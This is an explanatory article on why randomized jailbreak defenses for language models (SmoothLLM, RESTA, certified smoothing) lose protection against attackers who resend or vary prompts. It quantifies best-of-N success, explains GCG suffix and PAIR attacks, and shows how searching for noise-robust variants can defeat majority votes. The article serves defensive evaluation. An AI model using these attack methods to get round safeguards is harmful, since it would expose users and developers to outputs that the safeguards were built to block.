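# How repeated querying erodes the protection of randomized language model defenses

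## Why does a defense that usually works fail against someone who keeps trying?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in response to a prompt. Its developers train it to refuse some requests, like those for help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer, and many also add filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to produce output its developers trained or configured it to refuse.

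Since 2023, researchers have proposed defenses that use random noise to block jailbreaks. Some come with a mathematical bound on the chance that an attack succeeds. The bound usually covers a single query, but an attacker may send thousands, so the protection against repeated attempts has to be calculated separately.

### Where the randomness comes from

Language models are random even without a defense. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. Another number, the seed, fixes the sequence of random draws, so changing the seed can produce a different answer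 to the same prompt.

A model's refusals come from the same random sampling as its other answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of modest size under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and had another model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels under different combinations. At temperature 1, changing only the seed altered the label for 12% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, labels still changed for about 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labeling. The least stable cases were mostly requests to reproduce copyrighted text, so the instability is probably smaller for the requests people worry about most.

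A randomized defense makes fresh random draws each time it processes a prompt, so it may block a prompt once and let the identical prompt through the next time. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), for example, makes several copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy and has the model answer them all. If most of the answers are harmful, it returns one of them; otherwise it returns a harmless one.

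The defender chooses n, the number of noisy copies within one query, and the attacker chooses N, the number of queries.

### The attacker

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and do. Here the attacker can send prompts and read answers, but can't see the model's weights, its internal probabilities or the defense's random draws. The attacker can make N attempts and needs only one to succeed. The attacker loses almost nothing when the model refuses, and nobody can take back a harmful answer once the attacker has seen it.

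In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of attacker against image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. They called the effect the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. Their attacker does not improve the input between attempts. They have in mind a setting where each query takes few resources and carries little risk, and the reward for fooling the system is high.

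Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pointed out in its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5 that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The assumption that an attacker can send queries without limits or monitoring is deliberately harsh, and a defender can try to impose both.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that each attempt gets past the defense with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker goes home empty-handed only in that last case. The probability of at least one success is therefore

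1 − (1 − p)^N.

A defense that stops 99% of attempts has p = 1%. The table shows the attacker's chances against this defense and against one that lets through a tenth as many attempts.

| Attempts (N) | At least one success, p = 1% | At least one success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 69 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 459 | 99% | 37% |
| 4,603 | practically 100% | 99% |

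A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success is only about 63%. Some series of a hundred attempts contain two or three successes, which offset the roughly 37% of series that contain none.

Solving the formula for N shows that an attacker needs ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) attempts to reach a success probability q. For small p, this is about 0.7/p for a 50% chance of success and 4.6/p for a 99% chance. Making p ten times smaller therefore only multiplies the number of attempts by about ten, which hinders a person typing prompts by hand more than it hinders a script.

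Lucas and colleagues reach the same result from the defender's side. If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, which approaches zero as N grows unless p is 1. They compare this with a classifier that reuses the same noise for every query. That classifier always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

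### An average for the defender, a maximum for the attacker

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR). Robey and colleagues compute it in the ordinary way, as the share of attack prompts that get a harmful response when each prompt is tried once. For a persistent attacker, the relevant figure is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The ordinary ASR is ASR@1. An attacker who makes N attempts and keeps any that succeed is running a best-of-N attack.

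Developers mostly publish averages over attempts, and the same average can correspond to very different values of ASR@10. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, with the company's extra safeguards switched off, refused 90.3% of the time when testers ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. That leaves about 59 non-refusals in 610 runs. If the model went along with the same six requests nearly every time and refused all the others, ASR@10 would be about 10%. If every request instead had the same 9.7% chance of getting through on each run, the formula would give an ASR@10 of 64%.

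News coverage has the same ambiguity. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier that screens requests blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If each case is an independent attempt, the defense is near the p = 1% column of the table, or better. If each case is a prompt that the classifier always judges the same way, resending the prompt doesn't change whether it is blocked.

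Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Depth, Not Breadth* that the attacker experiences the maximum over the draws, while safety results are reported as means. On one model, a defense that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts still failed on 12 of 100 harmful requests within 100 attempts each. A separate classifier that stopped only 95.6% of attempts failed on 10. Choosing the defense with the better average would therefore have given no extra protection against this attacker.

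An attacker who gets a usable answer doesn't need the prompt to work again, so a defender's exposure depends on whether any attempt succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that this best-of-N view exaggerates, because it counts a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. They would count a jailbreak only if several repeated evaluations all come out harmful. That rule is sensible for checking whether a published attack reproduces, but it is a poor guide to a defender's exposure.

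Repeated attempts can also make a defense look weaker than it is, because the judge makes mistakes. A judge is the program, often another language model, that labels each answer harmful or harmless. If it sometimes flags harmless answers, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to its mistakes as well as the model's. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks. A stricter judge counted half of them, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. A high attack success rate over N attempts (ASR@N) means little unless we know how often the judge mislabels answers.

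### What the formula assumes

The simple formula assumes that p is the same for every request, but in real data it varies. If p had been 4.4% for every request, the classifier that stopped 95.6% of attempts would have failed on about 99 of the 100 requests within 100 attempts. It failed on only 10, because its failures were concentrated on a few requests. At the other extreme, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports requests that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries.

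Putting the average p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N overstates how many requests eventually get past the defense, as long as the attempts are independent. The curve flattens as p grows, so for a fixed average p, any variation in p between requests lowers ASR@N. The same calculation can also badly understate the danger for requests where p is high.

The formula's other assumption is that attempts are independent, but they may not be. An attacker gains from repetition only if something changes between attempts. Zhang and colleagues discovered that part of their own test had sent a fixed prompt to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the hundred stored responses, though all genuine, amounted to a single attempt. They raised the temperature and ran everything again.

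### Resampling and variation

An attacker can keep trying through resampling or variation. Resampling means sending the same prompt again and relying on new random draws in the model or the defense. Variation means changing the prompt at each attempt.

The Llama 2 experiment used pure resampling, since the wording of its 50 requests never changed. Under the stricter judge, none of the requests succeeded with a single answer each, but 25 of the 50 had succeeded after 100 answers each. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a common program for running open models.

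Variation works even where resampling does not. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares the two at temperature 0. Repeating the standard wording of a request five times never changed the judge's safety label, although the text of the answers often differed. Trying a handful of rewordings raised the share of requests with an unsafe answer to between 1.3 and 2.2 times the share for the standard wording. (The label flips that Larsen saw at temperature 0 sit awkwardly with this. A three-way label that includes partial help is easier to flip than a verdict of safe or unsafe, which may account for some of the difference.)

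Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, varied prompts in crude ways, such as adding random capital letters and scrambling words. After 500 attempts per request, this succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as resending the same prompt unchanged on three leading models of the day. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. So a successful variant is seldom reliable, and its success usually reflects both a moderately high chance of working and luck.

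Resampling keeps p fixed, while each variation has its own p. If the attacker picks variations at random, without learning from earlier answers, the formula still holds for a given request, with p as the average over all the variations. An attacker who does learn will raise p over successive attempts, so the formula will give too low a figure.

Resampling and variation require different remedies. Removing the randomness from the model and the defense stops resampling from working, but not variation, because a changed prompt is a new input and may get a different verdict even from a fully deterministic system.

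### Luck and averaging

Repetition can weaken a defense through averaging as well as luck. In loss by luck, the only kind discussed so far, the attacker needs only one success among N attempts and discards the failures. In loss by averaging, the attacker keeps the failures too, because many noisy answers together reveal what each one hides.

Suppose one wording of a request gets past the defense 10% of the time and another 15%, and the attacker wants to know which is better. One answer to each is almost no help. The standard error of a success rate measured over N attempts, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/N). After 1,000 answers to each wording, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is easy to detect. The attacker can then drop the weaker wording and build on the stronger.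 The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

Randomized defenses for image classifiers have failed this way before. Lucas and colleagues recount how one published defense applied random transformations to each picture to try to mislead an attacker who was adjusting the picture step by step. Later attackers overcame the defense by applying the same transformations themselves and working out which adjustments helped on average. Those attackers had a copy of the model to practice on. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to average over repeated queries, and the number needed depends on how much each answer reveals. Differential privacy, a theory first developed to hide one person's record in a database by adding noise, has exact rules for adding up how much a series of answers reveals.

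## What does a noise-based defense promise about a single query?

Noise-based defenses offer different kinds of guarantees. SmoothLLM guarantees a minimum probability of stopping an attack prompt if the prompt is fragile enough. Guarantees adapted from image recognition give a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the verdict.

### How SmoothLLM handles a prompt

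Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM mainly against attack suffixes. An attack suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The best-known way to find one is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search that by default makes about 256,000 queries per suffix. A few random typos usually break these suffixes, while an ordinary request with a few typos still makes sense.

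SmoothLLM uses this fragility by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote on the model's answers. It typically makes 20 copies or fewer and changes q% of the characters in each, by swapping characters for random ones, inserting extra ones or overwriting one continuous patch. It can't detect where a suffix begins, so the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt. A judge then labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The harmful label wins only if more than half of the answers receive it, so a tie counts as harmless. The defense returns a random answer with the winning label.

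The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defense swaps 16 characters in each copy, about 9 of them in the suffix.

Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Another attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in more persuasive words. The defense only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The noise also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

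To recover that performance, Robey and colleagues tried answering the original, unscrambled prompt whenever the vote came out harmless. They report about the same protection as before. This is puzzling because an attack that fails under scrambling produces a harmless vote, and the model then answers the original prompt, which still contains the working suffix.

An attacker succeeds more often with full access to the model and the defense. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, and three models defended by SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68% of 50 harmful requests. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so some of the other answers may have been harmless nonsense. But Chen, Wei and colleagues think the true protection is weaker than these figures suggest, because noise can make a working suffix harder to find even when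 one exists.

### The certificate and its assumption

SmoothLLM also comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds if its assumptions are true. It concerns the defense success probability (DSP), the chance that the defense returns a harmless answer to a given attack prompt.

Let α be the probability that one noisy copy of the prompt gets a harmless answer. The defense scrambles each copy independently, so the chance that at least half of the n answers are harmless is

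DSP = Σ C(n, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(n−t), summed over t from n/2 (rounded up) to n.

Each term is the probability of exactly t harmless answers, and C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies they come from.

The guarantee now depends on α. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack works as long as fewer than k characters of the suffix have changed and always fails once k or more have. Under that assumption, α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix, which can be calculated from the lengths of the prompt and the suffix.

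A majority vote helps the defender only if α is above one half. If α is 40%, the chance of a harmless answer falls from 40% with a single copy to about 25% with a vote of 11 copies and about 2% with 101.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a condition that covers any vote of this kind. The vote comes out harmless with probability at least 1 − η if

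α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/η) / (2n)).

With ten copies and a target of 95% (η = 0.05), α must be at least 89%. Adding copies lowers this requirement toward one half. The exact formula above often gives a much lower failure rate than the bound from Lin and colleagues, which they call tight. For α = 93% and ten copies, their condition guarantees a failure rate of at most 2.5%, while the exact rate is about 0.002%.

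Their own defense tries to raise α by scrambling each copy and then repairing it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before passing it to the model. The repair step comes from SemanticSmooth, an earlier defense that rewords the copies instead of scrambling their characters. Lin and colleagues argue that rewording changes the attack string further while restoring text the model can read.

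### Attacks fade gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attack strings are k-unstable. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, changed more and more characters in the attack strings, and measured how often the attacks still worked on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. If the strings were k-unstable, the success rate would drop to zero at some number of changes. Instead, it decayed roughly exponentially and leveled off above zero.

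For GCG attacks on Llama 2, they fitted these curves, where k is the number of changed characters:

- Swaps: success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
- Patches: success rate = 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

| Characters changed | Attack success, swaps | Attack success, patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Limit for large k | 1.3% | 4.3% |

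Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the shape of the decline in attack success by supposing that each suffix has a few critical characters. If each change has the same independent chance of hitting one of them, the probability that the attack survives shrinks by a constant factor with every change. Swaps are scattered across the suffix and soon hit a critical character, whereas a patch can land in a stretch that has none. The success rate of PAIR attacks falls more slowly and levels off higher because they rely on the prompt's meaning, which a few typos leave intact.

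The leftover success rate may partly be an artifact of the judge. Robey and colleagues noticed that models often reply to a badly scrambled prompt that it makes no sense, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks. These errors might explain a floor of about 1%, but not the gradual decline at small k, which is enough on its own to rule out a sharp threshold.

### A weaker condition, and a worked case

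Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the threshold with a condition they call (k, ε)-unstable: once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero brings back the original guarantee that k changes always stop the attack. This ε is the success rate of a damaged attack and has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy. (Lin and colleagues use the same letter for yet another quantity, the one written η above.)

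The formula for the DSP stays the same, but α now has a lower bound:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k of the changes land in the suffix).

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study, a hypothetical organization runs Llama 2, wants to stop GCG attacks at least 95% of the time, and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps falls below 5% at k = 5.5, so the organization sets k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense swaps 10% of the total, or 24 characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that n = 10 copies are typically enough.

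With these numbers, at least 6 of the 24 swaps land in the suffix 97.8% of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α ≥ 92.9%, and the DSP follows from the formula:

| Copies (n) | Guaranteed defense success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Ten copies are far more than the organization needs. Two are enough, and two do better than three because a tie counts as harmless.

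The choice of noise matters. On the fitted curve for patches, the attack's success rate doesn't fall to 5% until about 28 characters have changed. The defense changes only 24, so the organization couldn't set ε = 0.05 with patches.

A more serious problem with the 99.998% figure is that ε is defined for one particular suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose 7% of suffixes survive any amount of scrambling and the other 93% always break. The average α is still 93%, but a vote fails on that 7% no matter how many copies it uses, so the organization misses its target. The organization could rely on the table only if it knew that no suffix was much sturdier than average, and an attacker has every reason to look for one that is. Kumarappan and Mehrotra do say that the fitted numbers apply only to the model and attack they came from, and that each deployment therefore needs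 its own measurements.

### The certified radius

SmoothLLM is based on randomized smoothing, a method for making image classifiers more reliable. Smoothing replaces a classifier's decision on an input with its most common decision over many noisy copies of that input. The resulting guarantee holds against any attack that changes the input by no more than a certain amount.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. They add an independent random amount to every pixel and ask which label the classifier gives most often. That label stays the same for every altered image within a distance r of the original, where

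r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)).

- r is the certified radius. It measures straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p₊ is the probability, under the noise, that the classifier gives the most common label, or a lower bound on that probability.
- p₋ is the probability of the runner-up label, or an upper bound on it.
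- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Similarly, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose the noise has σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each, and the smoothed label would still be "cat".

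The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the label flips once fewer than half of the copies are labeled "cat". Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that flips soonest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the move. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" after a move of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This probability falls to one half at d = 0.64. No method can certify a larger radius from p₊ and p₋ alone, because the real classifier might be this worst one. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, later derived the same radius from differential privacy.

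More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues labeled 67% of images correctly with σ = 0.25, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, they labeled 44% correctly and certified 12% to a radius of 3.

### The ideal decision, the vote and the single pass

The certified radius applies to an ideal decision that nobody can compute exactly. It is the most likely verdict over all possible noise, and finding it would take infinitely many copies. A working defense takes a vote over n copies, and some defenses just process one noisy copy and act on the result. The SmoothLLM case study shows how much these can differ:

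| What decides | Can the verdict change on a repeat of the same prompt? | Harmless result if α = 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal smoothed decision | No | Always |
| Vote over ten copies | Yes | 99.998% of the time |
| Single noisy pass | Yes | 93% of the time |

Resending the same prompt therefore helps an attacker only against a finite vote or a single pass.

The gap is widest near the edge of the certified radius. In the "cat" example, suppose the attacker moves the image by 0.6, just inside the radius of 0.64. The certificate still holds, because the ideal decision remains "cat". But the probability that a single noisy copy gets that label may have fallen from 90% to 53%, and a vote over 11 copies may then be wrong about 41% of the time.

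Cohen and colleagues deal with this by estimating the decision and the radius from random copies. They can make the chance of error as small as they like by taking more copies, but this soon requires a lot of computation when a language model has to write an answer for each one.

### How large a change to a prompt can anyone certify?

The Gaussian radius doesn't apply to text because numerical noise can't be added to a word. In certificates for text, the size of an attack is usually the number of tokens the attacker has replaced.

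Chen and colleagues certify a harm detector, a model that scores how harmful a prompt is. The certificate covers the detector's verdict but not the answers of the language model it protects. One version of their defense hides each token with probability β, averages the detector's scores over the noisy copies of the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability β^d, the noise hides all d of them, and the altered copy is then identical to a copy of the original, so the detector must give it the same score. Even if the detector gave every copy of the original the maximum score of 1, no one could guarantee the altered prompt an average score above β^d. With β = 10%, that limit is 0.1 for one replaced token, 0.01 for two and 0.0001 for four.

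A majority vote has a threshold of 0.5, so with this much noise it can't certify even one replaced token. To certify d replacements, the noise would have to hide all of them in more than half of the copies, which would usually ruin the prompt too. Chen and colleagues instead use a threshold of 0.000046. With a detector that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the defense flags a prompt when the detector labels more than 46 copies in a million harmful. When they recalculated their results with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average certified radius fell to zero.

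At the low threshold, with GPT-4o as the detector and noise that replaces tokens at random, the certificate covers 2.02 replaced tokens on average. This is close to the limit of about 2.1 from the paper's own hand count. Beyond that limit, a typical request in the test set is no longer certain to be harmful, since changing one more word could turn it into a different request.

They report a larger radius in a test modeled on suffix attacks. In this test, they leave the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, add padding at the end, and apply stronger noise to everything but those ten tokens. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, the average radius is 6.41. This counts replaced tokens within the noisy region, so it doesn't mean the defense is safe against every six-token suffix. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted text, and GCG attacks typically add about 20 tokens.

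These figures also required a million noisy copies of each prompt. A service that ran ten copies would almost never get a harmful verdict that occurs 46 times in a million, so the guarantee applies to the ideal decision, not to anything a chatbot could run on live traffic. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using one set of harmless prompts, and note that this doesn't show how often the defense would flag harmless prompts in general.

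Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger radius in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defense keeps a random share of the tokens in each copy, hides the rest and takes a majority vote. They also train the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG when each copy keeps 70% of its tokens.

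The defense can't certify even one changed token when each copy of the prompt omits a given token only 30% of the time. If the attacker changes one token, the original and altered prompts produce identical copies only when that token is omitted, which happens with probability ρ = 0.3. The defense's proof requires the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts to exceed 2(1 − ρ) = 1.4, but a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The theorem as printed requires only a gap above 1 − 2ρ. That condition doesn't follow from the proof, and even it would certify at most about 7 changed tokens.

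Under the proof's condition, the defense must hide more than half of the tokens before it can certify protection against any change. If it kept only 10%, it could certify protection against up to 6 changed tokens, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was then 34%, compared with 68% when it kept 90%.

### Noise in the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. A defense for text can therefore add Gaussian noise to those numbers inside the model.

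*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents such a defense, called RESTA. It makes ten noisy versions of the embedded prompt, and the model predicts the next token of the answer from each one. RESTA adds the most common prediction to all ten versions before the model predicts the next token. It does this only for the first 20 tokens, after which the model continues from the original prompt without noise. Hase and colleagues reason that an answer that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing, so protecting the opening is enough and avoids most of the extra computation.

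The RESTA experiments used a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. In the table, AlpacaEval is the rate at which a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, and IFEval is the share of prompts whose instructions the model follows.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 27.8% | 24% |
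| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not listed | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not listed | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA protects against PAIR better than SmoothLLM does and degrades ordinary answers less, although strong noise still lowers its IFEval score considerably. Hase and colleagues offer no certified radius, so the evidence for RESTA is limited to these measured success rates. The attack prompts came from a public collection and were not adapted to the defense.

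## How many attempts can a majority vote withstand?

To take a majority vote, the defender has to process several noisy copies of every query, including those from honest users. If the attacker keeps resending one prompt that the noise usually defeats, each extra copy makes an attempt less likely to get past the vote, and a few dozen copies can withstand a million attempts. But extra copies help an attacker who finds a prompt that usually survives the noise.

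### Ten copies against ten thousand attempts

Suppose each noisy copy of an attack prompt has a 90% chance of getting a harmless answer (α = 0.9). The defense takes a majority vote over the answers to ten copies and counts a tie as harmless. The attack succeeds only if at least six answers are harmful, which happens with probability 0.00015, or about once in 6,800 queries.

The defense draws fresh noise for each query, so repeated attempts with the same prompt are independent. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1.5% over 100 attempts, 14% over 1,000 and 77% over 10,000. The table shows how using more copies would change these chances.

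| Copies (n) | One query succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6,800 | 14% | 77% | practically 100% |
| 20 | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.07% | 0.7% | 51% |
| 30 | 1 in 270 million | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 0.4% |

Ten more copies make each attempt about 200 times less likely to succeed. The attacker then needs about 200 times as many attempts to have the same overall chance of success, while the defender only goes from 10 model runs per query to 20, or from 20 to 30.

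### Why copies grow only with the logarithm of attempts

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. On average, a share α of the answers is harmless. The vote fails only if the actual share drops below one half, and the probability of that is at most

exp(−2n(α − ½)²), for α above one half.

The condition from Lin and colleagues is this same bound, solved for α.

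Over N attempts, the total risk is at most N times the risk of one. To keep the total below some level β, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ ln(N/β) / (2(α − ½)²).

Each tenfold increase in attempts requires the same number of additional copies, about seven when α = 0.9, because N appears only inside a logarithm. At that α, keeping the total risk across a million attempts below 1% takes ln(100,000,000) / 0.32 = 57.6 copies, which rounds up to 58.

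The bound is cautious: by the exact formula, 30 copies would be enough for the million attempts.

The copies needed depend heavily on α, because the margin above one half is squared:

| α | Ten-copy vote fails | Copies that keep a million attempts under 1%, by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015% | 58 |
| 0.8 | 0.64% | 103 |
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 231 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 922 |

Lucas and colleagues also tested majority voting against repeated attempts on image classifiers. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, split the results into groups of n and took a vote within each group. The share of images that the classifier got right on every attempt fell as attempts increased, even with 100 copies per vote. Images close to the boundary between two labels would explain this, because at α = 0.55 a vote over 100 copies still fails about 13% of the time.

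### Who pays for the contest

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, since finding a suffix with GCG takes far more queries than the defense makes copies. But the attacker only has to do the search once, and can run it on an open model. After that, each time the attacker resends the suffix, the defender has to run the model n times. Against ten copies at α = 0.9, an even chance of success takes about 4,700 attempts, or 47,000 model runs for the defender.

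The defender also has to run the copies for honest users' queries. It can save some of that computation by stopping once half of the answers have come back harmless, which for most honest prompts happens after five copies out of ten.

Voting can also block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a four-copy version that sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals and returns one from the larger group. On 100 harmless prompts, it raised the share that Vicuna failed to answer from 8% to 20%. On 400 prompts from a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, the share rose from 16% to 31%.

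### What the 95% target means for a persistent attacker

The hypothetical organization in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study wants to stop an attack at least 95% of the time. Read literally, this target allows a 5% failure rate per query, which would give an attacker a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

The settings they recommend do far better than that, if their assumption holds for the prompt. The case study uses 5% both as the failure rate the organization accepts for the whole vote and as ε, the attack success rate it accepts for a single copy once enough of the suffix has changed. With ε = 0.05, α is at least 92.9%, and a vote over ten copies fails on only about 0.002% of queries.

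Kumarappan and Mehrotra also derive a tighter bound, which takes into account that an attack often fails even when fewer than six characters of the suffix have changed. This raises α to about 95% and lowers the failure rate to about 0.0003%.

| Failure rate per query | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the target, read literally) | 40% | 99% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
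| 0.002% (ten copies, α = 92.9%) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.0003% (ten copies, α ≈ 95%) | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

An organization that used only as many copies as the 95% target requires would be much worse off. Two copies are enough, with a failure rate of 0.5% per query, but an attacker would then have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A target meant for persistent attackers has to specify the number of attempts, N. For example, 14 copies at α = 92.9% would keep the total risk over 10,000 resends to about 1.3%.

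### When the attacker changes the prompt

All of this requires α to be above one half, because below that, adding copies helps the attacker. At α = 0.4, the attack gets past a vote over 10 copies 63% of the time and a vote over 58 copies about 92% of the time.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that, with enough samples, a majority vote settles on the answer that is most probable in a single sample, while best-of-N benefits from any answer that has a nonzero chance. A smoothing defense uses the majority vote, while its attacker uses best-of-N.

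An attacker who varies the prompt can therefore search for a version with α below one half. Suppose one variant in 1,000 has α = 0.4 and the rest have α = 0.9. If the attacker tries 1,000 variants at random, the chance of at least one success is 54% against 10 copies and 60% against 58. With 58 copies, the defender uses almost six times as much computation and is slightly less safe. The attacker's chance now depends mainly on how rare prompts with α below one half are, which adding copies doesn't change.

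The defender can weaken this reversal by requiring more votes for the harmful label. Robey and colleagues tried a rule that returns the harmful label only if every copy receives it. At α = 0.4, ten copies would then let the attack through 0.6% of the time instead of 63%, but about 115 attempts would still give the attacker an even chance of getting through at least once. They tested this rule only together with answering the original, unscrambled prompt, so their results don't show how well it works alone.

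### Does the reversal happen on real models?

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search for prompts that would beat their four-copy vote. The search scored each candidate by how likely the model was to begin a compliant answer, averaged over noisy copies, so it in effect favored prompts with a low α. This required the model's token probabilities, which an attacker who sees only answers wouldn't have. On Llama 2, the search succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 15% for a search against the model without the vote.

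Most of that increase came from the prompts. The search against the vote started from the other search's results, and its final prompts also worked 42% of the time on the undefended model. In the one run that compared identical prompts, the vote raised the attack success rate from 42% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Vicuna, the vote lowered the rate from 74% to 60% in the same kind of comparison. The vote also stopped every attack on Llama 2 that used a ready-made suffix, the kind of attack SmoothLLM was designed to stop.

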